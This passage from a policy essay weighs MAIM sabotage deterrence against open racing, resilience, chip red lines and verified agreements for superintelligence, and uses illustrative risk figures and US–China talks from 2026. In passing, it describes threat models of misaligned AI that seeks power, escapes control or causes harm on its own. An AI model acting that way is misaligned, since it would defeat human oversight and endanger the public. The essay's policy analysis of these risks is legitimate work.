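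Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid for superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 200 projects, it would flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. It could demand stronger evidence, but then it would miss more of the real bids.

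### The pressure to strike first

A government with alarming but uncertain evidence about a rival's AI project can attack now or wait to learn more. If it waits, the rival may come to dominate it if the alarm was real, and if it attacks, it suffers retaliation for nothing if the alarm was false. Suppose domination would do the government 100 units of harm and an attack would do it 30. If the attack would work, the government expects less harm from attacking whenever it puts the chance of a real bid for domination above 30 per cent. Seven in ten of the attacks it made at exactly 30 per cent confidence would hit harmless projects.

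Arnold also fears a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. This reasoning is familiar from nuclear crises, but it applies less well to AI. A first strike on an enemy's missiles can keep the enemy from firing them, whereas destroying a data centre leaves the rival's missiles and most of its hackers ready to retaliate.

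A stronger reason to attack early is that the chance may disappear. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. The threatener therefore has to act while its evidence is still weak. The rival also has one more reason to hurry, because finishing would end the danger of attack.

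Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had already criticised MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise one of their warnings as the danger of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. The three feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity because nobody could say when the critical moment had come.

Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In the model of missile strikes, an attacker needed to hit only several dozen sites, but a government that could reach just some of them would risk war and still leave much of the project intact.

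### When only missiles are left

The escalation ladder is supposed to keep missile strikes as a last resort. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could rule out the milder forms of sabotage, especially if large projects use huge numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software. A state that wanted to maintain its threat would then have only ballistic missiles left.

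They imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. It considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk a nuclear war over a mistake. This could happen even if security were imperfect, as long as one worried state could no longer do enough damage covertly.

Milder forms of sabotage may also stop working as they are used. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that each side will repair the weaknesses its rival has exploited until no such methods remain. A policy that began with cheap, deniable interference could then become a threat of war without any government having chosen that.

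Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence also requires each government to already believe that its rival regards AI beyond some point as intolerable. They recall a lesson of the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. In an AI crisis, that could be a company that continues a training run because nobody has told it that a foreign government now considers the run an act of aggression.

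### The advocates' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but deny that MAIM is the cause. They argue that a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival has a reason to disrupt the project whether or not anyone has written about deterrence. It would still have to act on poor intelligence and would still fear a sudden breakthrough. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

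They conclude that rational states will inevitably escalate unless something is done to promote cooperation. MAIM should then be compared with "unstructured preemption", in which states attack one another's projects without agreed limits or warnings. MAIM would tie sabotage to specific national security interests, and its agreed escalation ladder, talks and inspections should make a mistaken or excessive attack less likely. The simplest version needs no treaty, while more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

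They also expect threats to lead to cooperation. No wary government would accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect cheating and stop it, and the means of sabotage would let it stop cheating. They think the wish to keep deterrence stable could give governments the strong reason they would need to set up inspections quickly.

### What would happen without the threats

The reply succeeds if governments would otherwise sabotage one another, but so far there is little sign that they would. Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that a single, dramatic threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

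The claim that escalation is unavoidable also depends on how much a state would lose by coming second. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on this. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. If he is right, a country that lost the race would keep its nuclear deterrent and have far less reason to start a war.

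Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless may attack even though Fearon is right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that such a government may feel an "imperative to strike first". Better public analysis of what AI could do to nuclear forces might therefore reduce the risk of war without any threats.

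Whether a campaign for MAIM makes war less likely depends heavily on how likely states were to turn to sabotage without it. Suppose, for illustration, that unmanaged sabotage brings a 10 per cent chance of a great-power war, sabotage under MAIM's rules brings 4 per cent, and leaving rivals alone brings none. The campaign then lowers the risk of war only if states had more than a 40 per cent chance of turning to sabotage without it. If the rules cut the risk only from 10 to 7 per cent, that chance would have to be above 70 per cent.

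Talk of sabotage may also make it more likely, because an official who hears that a rival plans to sabotage AI projects will prepare to do the same. Several of MAIM's safeguards do not depend on threats. Governments can build data centres away from cities, set up emergency channels and explain what their largest sites are for while promising not to sabotage each other's projects. The fairest test of MAIM compares threats plus these measures with the measures alone.

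### An open race

In an open race, countries develop AI as fast as they can, with no sabotage to slow them down, and their haste makes the AI they build less safe. Brundage thinks companies already cut corners under commercial pressure, and expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

A race to AGI also carries a risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* describes three ways it could weaken nuclear deterrence. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great harm without crossing any recognised nuclear threshold. AI could help find missiles and submarines that now survive by staying hidden. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to call one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether a race or a deterrence regime is more likely to end in nuclear war.

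Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when nobody is sure what a rival has, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. If she is right, a threat that delays AI also prolongs the time in which a state could misjudge its rival, so *w* would grow along with *d*. But her argument depends on the racers being open with each other, and competition gives them a strong reason to be secretive.

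Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates threats of sabotage as less risky than an American government race to superintelligence. It rates the risk of war as "High" and the risk of misuse as "Low" in both cases, but it rates threats as less likely to lead to loss of control or to one group permanently imposing its values on the world. Compared with the current situation, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, the paper rates threats as better on loss of control and misuse but worse on war, which it rates as only "Mid" today.

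So they judge a sabotage regime safer than an arms race but still unacceptably dangerous, because it would leave the world exposed to misaligned AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could make AI systems more likely to seek power, because governments would want to train them to outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy and stop it from cheating. But they also say that governments would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much harm deterrence would add.

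### Restraint and resilience

A state can also use denial and punishment to prevent attacks on its own AI projects. Mueller adds a third method, rewarding a rival for not attacking. Punishment works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. The two main alternatives from RAND rely mostly on protection, and one also uses reassurance.

Mazarr starts from a different picture of AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a scientific advance and its practical use. No single moment would then give one country the power to dominate, and preventive war would make little sense. The more likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or an AI system that causes harm on its own. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

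- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and back this up with openness about their plans.
- Each side learns as much as it can about the other's progress and about early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- The United States keeps investing, so that it never falls far enough behind to panic.
- Society prepares for attacks and accidents, with stronger infrastructure, better cyber security, disaster planning and research on alignment.

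The strategy does not slow anybody down, and the continued investment could speed up AI development. But it could make AI safer, because developers who no longer fear sabotage have less reason to skip tests. The chance of war would probably fall too, as long as progress is gradual. Mazarr concedes that promises alone are weak when rivals trust each other so little. If AI systems suddenly began to improve themselves, a government that had relied on such a promise would have no agreed way to respond.

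Two parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody can destroy them in a surprise attack, but he wants the best possible knowledge of foreign projects. If both countries followed his advice on protection, neither would learn much about the other's projects, and secret projects would lose the outside scrutiny that might catch a dangerous fault.

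Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, is meant to help the United States avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or restrain it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI may give its adversaries. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War, when each superpower knew it could survive a first strike well enough to retaliate.

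The strategy would not slow AI projects directly, but it might reduce haste. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer takes fewer precautions the more it fears its rival's victory. A country that expected to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons would have less to fear. Attacks would also become less tempting, since they would achieve less. A rival might still read the new defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, especially if it could not build similar ones. Defences against another country's weapons may also be useless against a misaligned superintelligence, wherever it was built.

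### Earlier red lines on chips and computing power

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposes earlier red lines, on making advanced chips or gathering computing power. These would remove most false alarms. A foreign government would not need to work out what a chip factory was for, because building the factory would itself break the rule.

The slowing effect could be large, since strikes on the chip supply chain do the most damage before a rival has installed the chips it needs. The harm to safety would probably be small, because a project that stops this early has no nearly finished system to rush or smuggle away, although its owner might hoard chips for a hidden system. The rule would still miss a rival that found a way to do more with the chips it already had, as DeepSeek did.

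The main objection to these threats is that they could lead to war. The United States and China already have large stocks of chips and plan to buy many more, so either country would have to make the other stop something it was already doing. Schelling considered this harder than keeping a rival from starting. China might also have to threaten chip factories in Taiwan, which would tie a threat about AI to the most dangerous territorial dispute in Asia.

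*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains the value of an early line in terms of breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. The line is stable only if rivals can detect a breach and respond within that time. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But if AI systems that can do AI research already exist, breakout may be quick even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems, and nobody has a good way to prove that no copy remains.

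### A verified agreement

Two governments could also agree to limit AI development and let each other check compliance. Both would slow down, so neither would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Developers would have more time to test, and inspectors might notice faults. *h* could therefore be negative. Inspections would also correct many of the mistakes that lead to war, though an accusation of cheating could also start a crisis.

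Such an agreement would be hard to get. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons depend on specialised plants, which inspectors can examine without learning much else about a country. Military and civilian AI often run on the same hardware and can be the same software, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that a cartel of leading states and companies make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. That might reduce mistaken attacks, but it would not limit how capable the systems became.

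Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which tells each side whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which makes cheating costly. They say that enforcement would have to be very strong and respond even to small violations, and that few people have proposed ways to do this. Threats of sabotage could fill this gap, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. Threats are safer when they enforce a signed limit than when they enforce a vague red line, because both sides know what the limit is, inspectors can report on compliance, and a country that complies can expect its rival to stop too.

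### Comparing the policies

The table expresses these judgements in invented numbers. The chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, *q*, is still 0.5. *w* is now the total chance of a catastrophic war over AI, so an open race has a value of *w* too.

| Policy | *d* | *h* | *w* | Total risk if *r* is 0.2 | Total risk if *r* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 0 | 0 | 2% | 12.0% | 42% |
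| Sabotage threats against recursion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4% | 13.1% | 39% |
| Restraint or resilience | 0 | 0 | 1% | 11.0% | 41% |
| Early red lines on chips and compute | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Verified agreement | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1% | 5.0% | 17% |

For someone who thinks a superintelligence would probably be safe, resilience is the best option other than an agreement, because avoiding war matters more than delay. Someone who expects disaster would prefer even a fairly dangerous threat to resilience or an open race, since neither of those delays the system. Such a pessimist would favour the early red lines despite an 8 per cent chance of war. Fear of misalignment can therefore justify taking serious other risks, and a pessimist who is mistaken could do great harm.

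An agreement is the best outcome in both columns, but no government can choose it alone. Suppose a government that seeks one without threats has a 20 per cent chance of success and otherwise ends up in an open race. Its total risk is 10.6 per cent if *r* is 0.2 and 37 per cent if *r* is 0.8. In the first case, threats do better only if they raise the chance of an agreement to more than 31 per cent. In the second, they do better as long as that chance stays above about 9 per cent. Whether threats make an agreement more or less likely is therefore decisive for the optimist but matters much less for the pessimist.

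### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI without any public threat to sabotage each other's projects. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

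The White House uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the dialogue covers AI in general despite its name.

On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that through the dialogue the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences.

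BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They discussed superintelligence but did not define it. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

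EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the summit, and the dispute over those restrictions is unresolved. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

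Nothing announced so far limits AI capabilities, provides for inspections or sets a red line, so the talks do not slow AI development. Exchanging test methods could make both sides' systems a little safer. The promise about military decisions makes one route to accidental war less likely, but it does not cover AI systems that do AI research, the activity that worries Hendrycks and Khoja most.

The talks began without threats, which counts against the view that governments need the danger of sabotage before they will cooperate. But the talks have produced no verification, which is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that governments will be slow to accept it without a strong reason.

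The incident channel addresses mistaken attacks most directly. A government alarmed by a rival's sudden purchase of chips could ask about it before acting, and a government whose AI system had escaped could warn the other and ask for help. The second government would be less willing to send that warning if the other had threatened to sabotage any project that seemed out of control.
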